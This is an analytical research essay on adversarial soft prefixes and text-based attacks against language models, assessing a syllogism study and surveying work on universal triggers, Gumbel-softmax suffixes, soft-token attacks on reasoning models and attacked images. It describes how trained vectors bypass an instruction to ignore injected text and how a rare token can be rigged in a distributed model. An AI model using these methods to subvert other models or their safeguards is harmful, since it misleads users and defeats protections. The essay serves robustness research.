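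A probe, a small classifier trained here to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states, could test this. Researchers could train one for each layer on questions without a prefix, then apply it to the same model with a prefix, using logical forms that were not in the probe's training data. If the probes for the late layers still separated valid from invalid arguments, the information would have survived the change of answer. Chen's activation analyses did not include such a test.

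The probe's accuracy alone could be misleading, because a prefix that pushed all the internal states in one direction might make the probe label everything "invalid". The AUC would avoid this problem, as it does for the model's own scores. A probe can also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has computed, so its results would need to be compared with those from a randomly initialised network, as in *Probing via Prompting*. Even a successful probe would show only that the information was present, not that the model was still using it.

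## What a changed answer proves

A trained prefix contains so many adjustable numbers that it might change almost any correct answer, including one that no typed text could change. Changing an answer this way therefore doesn't by itself prove that the answer was unstable.

### The capacity of free vectors

An embedding in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, so training a prefix of 16 vectors adjusts 65,536 numbers. Specifying a choice between two answers takes only one bit.

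Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output such numbers can control. Each attack added trained values to the embeddings of the first few tokens of a random text. The aim was to make a frozen model continue with a particular sequence of random tokens, and an attack succeeded only if every token was right. Because the added values had no size limit, this amounts to replacing the embeddings with free vectors. The longest sequence that attacks could produce half the time followed a simple formula:

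t_max = κ × f × a / n

Here a is the number of attacked tokens, f is the fraction of each embedding's entries that training may change, and n is the number of texts for which the same added values must work, each with its own target sequence. The constant κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can set by fully controlling one embedding. The last column below converts κ into the number of input bits an attacker must control to set one output bit.

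| Model | Entries per embedding | κ | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

Putting distance between the attacked embedding and the target did little to prevent the attack. In the smallest Pythia model, 100 ordinary tokens between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, an attack on one embedding could still control about eight tokens.

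*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measures capacity by training vectors from which a language model can reproduce a given passage. In theory, 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can encode about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. The longest passage that any model reproduced almost perfectly from a single vector was 1,568 tokens. The small Llama-3.2-1B needed only 16 vectors for 7,168 tokens, or 448 tokens per vector. That is over three times what Fort found for a Pythia model with embeddings of the same size, perhaps because real text is more predictable than random tokens.

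These vectors don't seem to work by summarising the text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up that adds tokens one by one to find the exact limit, reports that the model loses its abilities on other tasks, which a summary would preserve. A vector can apparently determine a model's output without conveying anything like the meaning of that output.

By Fort's ratios, a prefix might fit each of Chen's training questions separately. Choosing 128 two-way answers independently takes 128 bits. At 25 input bits per output bit, that requires 3,200 bits, or 200 sixteen-bit numbers, which is about a twentieth of one vector in Qwen3-8B. This is a long extrapolation, because Fort's attacks covered at most eight texts at once, and 100 training steps might not find such a prefix. But the prefix has 65,536 numbers, about 330 times as many as this estimate requires, so it could have enough capacity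 even if the estimate is much too low.

For a single question, we should expect training to find a prefix that changes the answer, whether or not the answer is stable. Suppose training could flip every unstable answer and 98% of stable ones. Someone who thought an answer had a 50% chance of being unstable should raise that estimate to only 50.5% after seeing it flip. A failure to flip the answer would be more informative, although it might only mean that training stopped too early.

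### Effects on unseen questions

Chen's stronger evidence is that a single prefix changes answers on logical forms it wasn't trained on. Spare capacity can't explain this, because a prefix that had only fitted its training questions one by one would have no particular effect on new ones.

A rough calculation shows what such transfer requires. If training changes the prefix by a small amount δ, the answer margin for question x changes by about

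g(x) · δ

where g(x) is the gradient, the direction in which changing the prefix raises that margin fastest. Training moves the prefix roughly along an average of the training questions' gradients. The margin on a new question rises only if its gradient points in a similar direction, so successful transfer reveals a direction of influence that many questions share.

Random vectors with the same norm as the trained prefix changed few answers, so large, unfamiliar input isn't enough to produce the effect. But random prefixes would probably change few answers in any model, even one whose answers a trained prefix could change very easily. In a space with D dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/√D of the effect of the best direction. With 65,536 dimensions, that is 1/256, and even the best of 1,000 random directions would reach only about 1/80. These fractions are only illustrative,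 because the approximation breaks down for large changes.

A shared direction isn't necessarily a flaw either. A model that can follow the instruction "answer 'invalid' to everything" must have some way of turning earlier input into that answer for every question, and prefix training may find it. The failure is that the model doesn't ignore the prefix, even though Chen's prompts tell it to ignore whatever comes before the instruction. Flipped answers on unseen forms are therefore better evidence that the model can't ignore certain input than that its grasp of syllogisms is weak.

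Chen did not include a control in which prefixes are trained to produce a randomly assigned answer to each training question. This could show how special the shared direction is. If 100 steps were enough to fit random answers too, success on the training questions would mean very little. If random answers took far longer to fit, the push towards a single answer would be unusually easy to find.

### Targets that prefixes cannot reach

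Unconstrained prefix vectors can't make a frozen model do everything. Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict flips of a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random for each sequence. They then froze the network and trained prefixes of six vectors to adapt it to new sets of sequences.

The prefix made the network's predictions optimal when every sequence came from a coin that landed heads 20% of the time. In a second test, each sequence came from one of two coins, which landed heads 20% or 80% of the time. The prefix improved these predictions, but they weren't optimal until the network's weights were retrained, even when the prefix was lengthened to 25 vectors.

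The two-coin task requires a different way of updating on the flips. After six heads in ten flips, a predictor designed for the two coins assigns a 94% probability to the 80% coin, and therefore a 76% probability to heads on the next flip. A predictor that starts with all biases equally likely gives heads only 58%. Flips placed before a sequence can concentrate the second predictor's probabilities around one bias, but can't split them into separate peaks at 20% and 80%. This theory covers only prefixes made of real flips, so free vectors might have overcome the limit, but they didn't in the experiment.

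Always answering "invalid" is more like the single coin, because it is one simple behaviour regardless of the question. The limit therefore doesn't make Chen's flips more surprising. The limit might matter for a prefix that had to change the answer on some valid forms and keep it on others.

Another of the coin experiments weakens the inference that an answer was unstable because a prefix changed it. Genewein and colleagues also trained prefixes for a transformer with random weights. With these prefixes, the transformer came fairly close to the best predictions on the two-coin task, though its performance declined rapidly beyond 50 flips, the length used to train the prefixes. The network had learned nothing about coins, so a prefix can sometimes produce behaviour that training had not made the model tend towards. However, the task was very simple, so the result may not carry over to language.

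### Vectors that no text produces

A critic could also object that no text produces these vectors, so someone who can only type cannot enter them. In Genewein and colleagues' plots of their transformer's internal states, soft prefixes moved the states outside the region that real sequences reach. A model whose answers no text can change could still fail Chen's test.

Some systems accept vectors from outside the vocabulary. Fort points to models that insert encoded images between word embeddings, and to retrieval systems that add documents as vectors. The Qwen3.6 and Gemma versions in the syllogism study can also process images, although Chen used only text. But an attacker who supplies an image can insert only vectors that the image encoder can produce, and these may not include an effective prefix.

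The main reply to the objection is that the test compares models under a controlled intervention and doesn't forecast ordinary use. Chen proposes using it to check whether newer models are more robust as well as more accurate. Users can't enter the vectors, but that doesn't matter for this comparison as long as the intervention is equally strong for every model.

That condition is hard to meet. Chen used the same prefix lengths and number of steps for all three models, but the prompts and sets of eligible questions differed. Equal lengths don't guarantee equal strength, because eight vectors contain more adjustable numbers in a model with longer embeddings. Even a fair ranking would be relevant to ordinary use only if models that resist trained vectors also tend to resist misleading text.

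### Stability as a cost

If a strong enough prefix can change almost any answer, it is more useful to ask how strong the prefix has to be. The stability of an answer to question x could then be defined as

stability(x) = the lowest cost of any prefix that raises M(x) above zero

The difficulty of changing an answer could be measured by the number of vectors in the prefix, their norm, or the training steps or examples needed to find them. For a set of questions, the measure could be the lowest of these values at which one prefix flips half of the targeted examples it wasn't trained on. A prefix of 16 vectors might flip 90% of the answers in each of two models, while a single vector flips 80% in one model and 5% in the other. Testing only the longer prefix would miss that difference.

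Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, used the number of vectors to measure how far a model is from a given behaviour. The conditional distance is the smallest number n for which the loss L(n) falls to a chosen threshold. Where no threshold is obvious, Nordby looks for saturation, the point at which another vector barely helps:

L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

for some small ε. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would count any improvement as saturation.

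The distances varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the loss for a Pythia model with 70 million weights on two tasks, repeating a one-token string and predicting chess moves. A dash means Nordby did not test that length.

| Vectors | Loss, repetition | Loss, chess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 256 | – | 1.01 |
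| 512 | – | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | – | 0.995 |

A prefix of four vectors was enough for repetition, but chess predictions kept improving up to about 512 vectors. Even a larger model with the longest prefix struggled to produce legal moves, so a lower loss didn't mean the model could play chess.

Nordby also tried to undo a model's training as a chatbot, which is closer to a test of stability. The chat version of TinyLlama predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the original version, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310. With a prefix of 64 trained vectors on each version, the losses were 2.294 and 2.285, so the gap shrank by nearly two thirds, although the chat version was still more likely to write dialogue. Both versions need equally long prefixes for a fair comparison because the vectors also helped the original version adapt to the new text.

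A measured distance is an upper limit, since better training might find a shorter prefix that works. On a route-finding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16 in the two larger models, which Nordby attributes to stopping training early. Most runs hadn't converged, and the best training settings may differ between tasks and prefix lengths.

The syllogism study tells us little about these costs, because Chen kept most of them fixed or did not report their effects separately.

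| Cost | What Chen did |
|---|---|
| Number of vectors | Used 8 and 16, but combined the results |
| Norm | Set no limit on the learned prefixes |
| Training steps | Always used 100 |
| Training examples | Changed which forms were in the training set, but always included 12 from the targeted class |

The number of vectors may also be too coarse a measure for yes-or-no answers. Lester and colleagues got strong results from a single vector in their largest model, and by Fort's ratios one vector has far more capacity than these answers require. Training only some of a vector's entries would give a finer measure. Fort trained random subsets of an eighth, a quarter or half of the entries, and the results fitted the same formula.

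Fort also found that models of similar size can differ in how many input bits it takes to control each bit of output. Phi-1 and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model have equally long embeddings, but Phi-1 required about three times as many input bits. The reason is unclear, and a model that is harder to force into producing chosen random tokens may not be harder to sway in its logical judgments.

Norm measures how large an input has to be, whereas the number of training steps also depends on the optimiser and its learning rate. The number of training examples needed would show how easily the effect spreads. If a prefix trained on one valid argument flipped the answers to most of the others, the shared direction would be much easier to reach than if the prefix had to be trained on all 12. Chen's planned data release should let others compare prefixes of 8 and 16 vectors, but measuring the other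 quantities would require new training runs.

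## Soft prefixes compared with attacks in text

A model turns typed words into vectors before processing them, so every text prefix is also a possible soft prefix. The best soft prefix of a given length is therefore at least as strong as the best text prefix of that length. An attacker limited to text has fewer prefixes to choose from and a harder search, but can use the result on any system that accepts typed input.

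### Searching for tokens

A toy example shows why the search is harder. Suppose a prefix is a single number p, and the answer margin is M = 3 − 5(p − 1)². The vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings −1, 0.2 and 2.

| Value of p | Available as | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Token | −17 |
| 0.2 | Token | −0.2 |
| 1 | Free number only | +3 |
| 2 | Token | −2 |

At p = 0.2, the margin rises at a rate of 8 per unit of p. If p can take any value, increasing it in small steps leads to p = 1, where the answer changes. But no token in this example changes the answer. Someone choosing tokens would have to jump to p = 2, where a straight-line estimate gives a margin of +14.2 but the true value is −2, because the slope changes along the way.

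Real vocabularies are far too large to try every sequence. With 128,256 tokens, there are about 7 × 10⁴⁰ sequences of eight tokens, so every practical method tests only a small fraction of them.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a transformer, a set of questions with desired answers, and a limit on the prompt's length. They prove that deciding whether any hard prompt brings the average loss below a chosen value is NP-complete. This means that a proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult. The NP-completeness result holds even for a single question, and for a model that always picks the most likely next token.

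The proof relies on 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". For each puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore solve every such puzzle.

This is a worst-case result about transformers built for the proof, so effective text attacks on Qwen or Gemma may still be easy to find. The result also doesn't show that gradient descent finds the best soft prefix, since training can stop at one that is good but not the best.

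### Limits on what text can do

Yu and colleagues also prove that hard prompts can't solve every task. They assume a fixed transformer and a single prompt shared by all the questions. The prompt's length can grow only as a polynomial in the length of the longest answer, but the answers can be any length. Under these assumptions, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can reach a chosen loss on every possible set of answers. The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the shared prompt gets longer.

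The impossibility result depends on answers having unlimited length. Yu and colleagues prove that if answers have a maximum length, a transformer can be designed around the questions so that, for any set of answers, some prompt makes it give them. Chen's answers are a single letter or digit, so the result doesn't rule out a text prefix that works as well as the learned ones.

The paper presents this limit as a fundamental difference from soft prompts, which other researchers have proved can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that those proofs use different settings, including changes to the embedding layer. In coin experiments with a frozen network, Genewein and colleagues found a task that trained vectors didn't solve optimally.

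A simpler limit on attacks in text is the number of possible prompts. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, so eight tokens carry at most 136. Yu and colleagues use a similar argument to show that some long answers have no short prompt. Eight tokens could be just enough to set each of Chen's 128 training answers independently, but only if every possible pattern of answers had a sequence that produced it. Free vectors have far more capacity, but shifting answers towards "invalid" in general doesn't require it.

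A text prompt can also overwhelm a question through length alone. Yu and colleagues prove that with a long enough prompt, a model that gives some answer to one question is almost as likely to give the same answer to any other question with the same length and last token. Their proof is for answers longer than the question, so it doesn't cover Chen's case, but the cause is more general. As the prompt grows, the question receives a smaller share of the attention.

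A short prompt affects the average loss per token less as the answer gets longer. But that average might barely change even if the prompt changed the one word that states the conclusion.

Yu and colleagues also give a formula for how many examples are enough to guarantee that a prompt's success carries over to new questions. For eight tokens from the same vocabulary, it takes about 82,000 examples to be 95% confident that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the measured one. The formula depends on the number of possible prompts, so it doesn't cover free vectors. It also has to hold for every transformer, so a prompt may generalise from far fewer examples in practice. Chen's prefixes generalised after training on only 12 targeted forms.

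### From universal triggers to Gumbel-softmax suffixes

Universal triggers are short token sequences that cause errors on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues introduced them in 2019, and Chen calls them a particularly close precedent for the syllogism prefixes. Wallace and colleagues' method computes the gradient at the current trigger, uses it to choose replacement tokens with nearby embeddings, and repeats. As in the toy example, the gradient can point to a token that is actually worse.

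In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) search over mixtures of tokens instead. Each position in the suffix has a trainable score for every token in the vocabulary. The method adds random Gumbel noise to the scores so that training explores different tokens, and softmax turns the results into weights. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The weights vary smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them. When training ends, the highest-scoring token at each position goes into the suffix.

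A mixture of tokens can still succeed when each token fails on its own. In the toy example, putting 56% of the weight on the token at 0.2 and 44% on the token at 2 gives an average of 1 and a margin of +3. Keeping only the heavier token brings the margin back to −0.2. The weights therefore need to concentrate on one token during training. Lowering a setting called the temperature is meant to do this, but Soor and colleagues lowered it only from 1 to 0.9, which turns a 60/40 split into 61/39. Any further concentration must have come from the scores.

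The "calibrated" part of the method also does less than its name suggests. To correct for the model's general preference for some words, the loss subtracts how likely each answer word is after only the cue "The answer is:". This baseline is the same for every suffix, so if each answer had only one spelling, subtracting it would not change which suffix is best. With several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes.", it changes only how much each spelling counts.

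Soor and colleagues trained each suffix on five tasks at once, using Qwen2-1.5B, and placed it between the question and the answer cue. They excluded the answer words from the suffix. The table shows each model's accuracy without the suffix and the change in percentage points after adding a four-token suffix. None of the prompts included worked examples.

| Task | Qwen2-1.5B | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
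|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91%, −17.2 | 71%, −28.9 | 45%, −2.3 |
| Inference between sentences | 83%, −5.5 | 57%, −14.1 | 57%, −9.4 |
| Paraphrase detection | 77%, −28.1 | 73%, −45.3 | 73%, −40.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 74%, −16.4 | 69%, −0.8 | 49%, −14.1 |
| Physical reasoning | 64%, −6.3 | 48%, −0.8 | 55%, −3.1 |

The changes are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each task had 128 test questions. The smallest loss for Qwen2-1.5B would then be only seven questions, but the largest losses are much larger than chance would explain.

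Phi-1.5's results look like another case of answer preference. On four of the five tasks, its accuracy fell by exactly the same amount whether the suffix had four, six or ten tokens. The simplest explanation is that the model gave the same answer to every question in each of those tasks, whichever suffix it received. Its accuracy on paraphrases fell to about 28%. Always giving the rarer of the two answers could produce a score this low, while random guessing would score about 50%.

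Soor and colleagues also ran a four-token version of Wallace and colleagues' method on the same five tasks. It lowered Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy by at most three points when the prompt had no worked examples. A trained soft prompt did no better than this method after they replaced its vectors with the nearest tokens. But they don't report how well the soft prompt worked before that step, so the experiment compares ways of finding text and doesn't show how much stronger free vectors are than text.

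### Neutral phrases before a syllogism

Chen tested ordinary text on Qwen3.6 by searching a collection of short, neutral phrases for those that changed the most answers on the development forms. The search covered both directions and both answer formats, with two random seeds each.

| Direction | Answer format | Development flip rates | Test flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid to invalid | 1/0 | 8.3% and 12.5% | 0% and 0% |
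| Valid to invalid | A/B | 8.7% and 8.7% | 0% and 0% |
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 1/0 | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0% and 0% |
| Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | A/B | 4.3% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

Each development set has about 24 targeted questions, so even the highest rate amounts to only three changed answers. The phrases probably changed the answers to a few borderline questions by chance, as the best of the 1,000 random prefixes often did.

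In Chen's only worked example, the phrase "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot. calm compass needle." changed Qwen3.6's answer from "valid" to "invalid". The argument was "All Q are P, all R are Q, therefore some P are R", which modern logic counts as invalid because R may be empty. So the phrase may have led the model to follow that convention.

The phrases show that irrelevant words alone don't reproduce the learned effect, but they don't rule out that other text could. Chen chose the phrases from a fixed collection of harmless ones but optimised the vectors directly for wrong answers. A fairer test would run a token search, such as the Gumbel-softmax method, with the same loss, length and training forms as the vectors. A difference in flip rates would then come from the restriction to real tokens or from the difficulty of searching among them.

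Chen does not report testing a plain instruction to answer "invalid" every time, which would be another useful comparison. The model might ignore that instruction because Chen's prompts include a rule about ignoring earlier text. If it ignored the instruction but a learned prefix still changed its answers, the prefix would be bypassing a safeguard that works against readable text.

### Reading a soft prefix

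Text attacks aren't always readable either. One of Soor and colleagues' four-token suffixes is "dash OleDb dangling haste". A person can see that it doesn't belong in the prompt but can't tell from the words why it works.

The obvious way to express a soft prefix as text is to look up the token nearest each vector, as Lester and colleagues did, but that token may still be far away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found that replacing a trained vector with its nearest token removed its effect, and several attempts to prevent this failed.

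They also found that the entries of a Llama-based model's token embeddings had a standard deviation of about 0.02. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical embedding would then have a norm of about 1.3. If training left a prefix vector with entries of around 0.5, its norm would be about 32. Its distance from any typical token embedding would be between 30.7 and 33.3, so the "nearest" token would be hardly closer than the rest. Chen doesn't report the learned norms, but the training runs were long enough to move entries this far.

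Nearest tokens can also be misleading. Khashabi and colleagues showed that soft prompts can work well for a task while their nearest tokens form unrelated or contradictory text, a finding known as "prompt waywardness". A prefix that makes a model answer "invalid" could therefore have nearest tokens that read like an instruction to answer "valid".

The lookup also treats each vector separately, although the effect may depend on how the vectors interact. Shuffling the vectors in Gemma's prefixes removed 93% of the prefixes' effect on the margin, but it doesn't change each vector's nearest tokens.

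Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the model itself to describe a soft prompt. They run the model on the prompt and copy one layer's internal states at the prompt's positions. They paste these states into a second run, in place of filler tokens at the end of a list of task descriptions. The model continues the list, ideally by describing the task the soft prompt was trained for.

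For a prompt trained to classify sentiment, one description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions generally became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks, and longer prompts gave better descriptions. But some were partly wrong, such as one that added "neutral" to a task with only two labels. The example tasks in the list could have influenced the wording. When Ramati and colleagues used an empty or nonsensical list instead, the right labels still appeared, though in less consistent formats.

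The method can also reveal shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on a dataset in which certain words correlate with particular answers. For example, "outside" tends to occur when one sentence follows from another. Such words appeared in the descriptions early in training. When a description contained one of them, the model also tended to overpredict the associated answer, but it showed no such bias on average when the description didn't.

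Applying the method to Chen's prefixes might produce a description like "always answer invalid", which would support the answer-preference explanation, or one about counterexamples, which would suggest a change in reasoning. Neither result would be conclusive, because Ramati and colleagues tested only classification tasks and their descriptions don't necessarily work as replacements for the prompts. Descriptions from early in training were also often uninformative, so Chen's short training runs might not produce clear ones. Applying the method to a matched random prefix would show which words the model produces regardless of training.

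### Other models and access

Soor and colleagues' suffixes worked on two models that were not used to train the suffixes. Soft prefixes are less portable. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's internal representations generally transfer to other models less well than attacks on input data.

Models can behave alike while storing information differently. Suppose two models use vectors with two entries, and the answer depends on the first entry in one model and on the second in the other. Adding (3, 0) changes the margin by 3 in the first model but does not change it in the second. A typed word can have the same effect on both, because each model converts it into its own vectors. This explanation fits the exception that Gupta and colleagues found, where soft prompts transferred between models fine-tuned from the same original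 model. They caution that their soft-prompt training was unstable, which limits their conclusions about language models. Chen trained separate prefixes for each model and did not test them on the others.

Training a soft prefix by backpropagation requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of Chen's three models, run the models locally and place vectors directly at the input. Users of a text-only service can't supply vectors, but they could if the service accepted embeddings.

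Using a finished prefix is easier than training one. Sixteen vectors for Qwen3-8B take up about 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so they are easy to share. Once Chen's prefixes are public, others could load them into the same version of the model without training. Easy sharing also creates a risk for people who download prefixes meant to improve a model's performance, because they can't tell what a prefix does by reading its file. They can, however, compare the model's answers with and without the prefix on questions whose correct answers they know.

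Someone who distributes a modified model can also build the vectors into it. Zhang and colleagues did this by changing what the model stores for a rare token, so that typing that token could trigger the effect. A text-only service therefore protects its users only if its operator got the model from a trustworthy source.

Text attacks need no such preparation of the target. The search methods described here also use gradients, which require access to a model's weights, but an attacker can run the search on an open model and type the resulting text into another one. How well the text works on the second model varies widely, as the results for Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama show.

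## Longer reasoning and training as protection

The models in Chen's study had to answer straight away, but in ordinary use, models often write out their reasoning first. This changes what a prefix has to achieve. If r is the reasoning the model writes, the probability of the target answer under a prefix P is

p(target | P, x) = Σ p(r | P, x) × p(target | P, x, r)

where the sum covers everything the model might write. A prefix can therefore work through the reasoning, by making faulty arguments more likely, or around it, by making the model give the target answer whatever it has just written.

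Suppose a prefix makes 20% of the reasoning faulty, and the model's answer agrees with its reasoning 90% of the time. The target answer then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, so the model usually still gives the correct answer. If the prefix also made the model contradict sound reasoning 60% of the time, the target answer's probability would rise to 66%.

Longer reasoning could be expected to help for two reasons. Qwen3.6's margins on the targeted questions were small, and a written conclusion such as "so the argument is valid" would probably widen them greatly. A longer text also tends to reduce the prefix's share of attention. If the model attended equally to every position, eight prefix vectors would receive 2.6% of its attention with a 300-token prompt, and about 0.35% after it had written another 2,000 tokens. However, trained vectors can attract more than an equal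 share, and they are present while the model reasons as well as when it answers.

### Soft tokens against OpenAI's reasoning models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with varying amounts of reasoning. Several of their tasks have definite correct answers: adding two-digit numbers, multiplying them, and solving problems from MATH, a harder mathematics dataset. Some figure captions call the arithmetic problems four-digit, but the examples are two-digit problems such as 74 + 98.

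Each prompt contains an instruction to ignore everything between two tags, then the tagged span, then the problem. The attacker controls only the span and tries to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

In one attack, the researchers fill the span with soft tokens, which are free vectors like those in a soft prefix. They first collect the model's reasoning on a set of training problems. They then train the vectors to maximise

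log p(r | P, x) + log p(wrong answer | P, x, r)

and test them on other problems. The first term rewards the vectors for leaving the model's usual reasoning in place, and the second rewards a wrong answer after it. This objective is designed to work around the reasoning.

In one transcript, the problem asks for the smallest positive whole number b that lets x² + bx + 2008 factor into two brackets with whole numbers. Under attack from a single soft token, the model listed the factors of 2008, found the right pair (8 and 251) and reached the correct answer of 259. It also wrote that it should ignore the text in the tags, but its last line was "Answer: 42".

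More reasoning reduced the attack's success on nearly all the mathematical tasks. The models were most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. But Zaremba and colleagues found that the success rate of unrestricted soft tokens soon reached nearly 100% as the number of tokens increased. The paper shows the success rates only in plots and does not identify which of the two models these attacks used.

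The unrestricted vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the norm of ordinary embeddings. Most current language models rescale each vector before every layer. If o1 does this too, a vector with such a large norm would hardly change as the layers added to it, so it could supply nearly the same trained content to every layer. Chen's prefixes had no norm limit either, but after 100 training steps their vectors probably had only tens of times the norm of ordinary embeddings.

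The researchers therefore also tested vectors that they repeatedly shrank to the average norm of a real embedding. The task was multiplication, and the attack aimed to make the model give the correct answer plus 1. They varied the number of vectors and, in a separate test with two vectors, the number of training steps. More reasoning again helped the model, but with enough vectors the attack remained quite effective at every level of reasoning they tried. They caution that the norm limit makes the vectors harder to train, so a better attack may exist.

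A general preference for one answer could explain the syllogism results, but not the results for this goal. It could produce "invalid" or 42 every time, but not 6,193 for one problem and 3,499 for the next. The vectors must have made the model add 1 to a product it still calculated correctly, so soft tokens can do more than favour a fixed answer, even if that is mostly what Chen's prefixes do.

The experiment may make reasoning look more protective than it would be against Chen's prefixes, because the instruction to ignore the span comes before the span. In a left-to-right model, the vectors therefore can't alter how the model processes that instruction. Chen's prefixes come before the corresponding rule, so they can affect how the model processes it.

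The training objective could also explain some of the apparent protection from longer reasoning. As the reasoning gets longer, the wrong answer makes up a smaller part of the text whose probability the attacker maximises, which weakens the training signal for that answer. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a one-token answer, the answer is one token in 1,001. An attacker who gave the answer more weight might do better.

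More reasoning also doesn't protect every answer. Sometimes a model spends far longer on a problem than usual and gets stuck in an unproductive loop, which Zaremba and colleagues call "nerd sniping". Attacks succeeded more often on average in the longest 5% of cases than in those of median length, except at the lowest requested level of reasoning. An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning, and a text attack that told the model to think less worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. The soft tokens whose norm was kept within the normal range did not rely on shortening the reasoning, since they sometimes made it longer.

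### Attacks that corrupt the input

Reasoning was much less effective against altered images in OpenAI's tests. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that a version of o1 with vision was wrong on 46% of a set of attacked images with little reasoning and 39% with the most. They argue that a model must first be able to represent an attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it. They hypothesize that extra computation while answering helps more when the model's training data resembled the parts of the attacked input.

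The researchers test this on three related models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no training against attacks, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had light training of its image encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had extensive training on attacked images. The attacker uses the model's own gradients to change the pixels step by step until the model gives a chosen wrong answer, such as "Cube" for the shape of a football. The defence is a prompt containing a sentence that describes the object correctly and an instruction to trust the text if it conflicts with the image. To add computation, they repeat the sentence.

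The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed across 12 combinations of image and question. The percentages are the largest change allowed to any pixel, as a share of its full range.

| Model | Change allowed | No sentence | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 25% | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25% | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25% | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
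| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 6% | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 withstood all 100 steps of the attack with the smaller change. With the larger change, it gained far more from the defence than the other models did, as the hypothesis predicts. But two thirds of its gain came from the first copy of a sentence containing the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that this model can use a reliable hint under attack, which is different from working out the answer by longer reasoning.

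In a second experiment, which did involve reasoning, McDonald and colleagues gave the models 200 attacked images with 30 possible labels each and compared immediate answers with answers after a written description. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5. The researchers count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 images, so the evidence that the trained models benefited more is weak. Two much larger models without such training did badly on a harder version with 1,000 labels. Reasoning raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B.

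The researchers also tested a model with 20 billion weights that was trained for long reasoning. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they retrained its image encoder on attacked images. In reasoning about a picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times and the original model mentioned it four times. The original model concluded that there was no snout and answered incorrectly.

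None of these tests used soft prefixes or logical questions, and the correct answers were mostly the names or visible features of objects. They still suggest when reasoning would protect a model's answer to a syllogism. If a prefix only biases the model towards answering "invalid" and leaves its representation of the premises intact, the model could still reason its way to "valid". If the prefix distorts that representation, the model would reason from the wrong premises, like the model that couldn't find the snout. Running Chen's existing prefixes with reasoning switched on would help distinguish these cases, because the written reasoning would show whether the model still restates the premises correctly.

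In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning improved the robustness of open reasoning models or left it unchanged when only the final output counted. When the attacker could also see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust in all three settings they studied. This loss of robustness matters most when the reasoning itself could contain something harmful or secret. A mistake that the model corrects before answering would not count as a changed answer in Chen's sense.

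### Correct answers with spoiled reasoning

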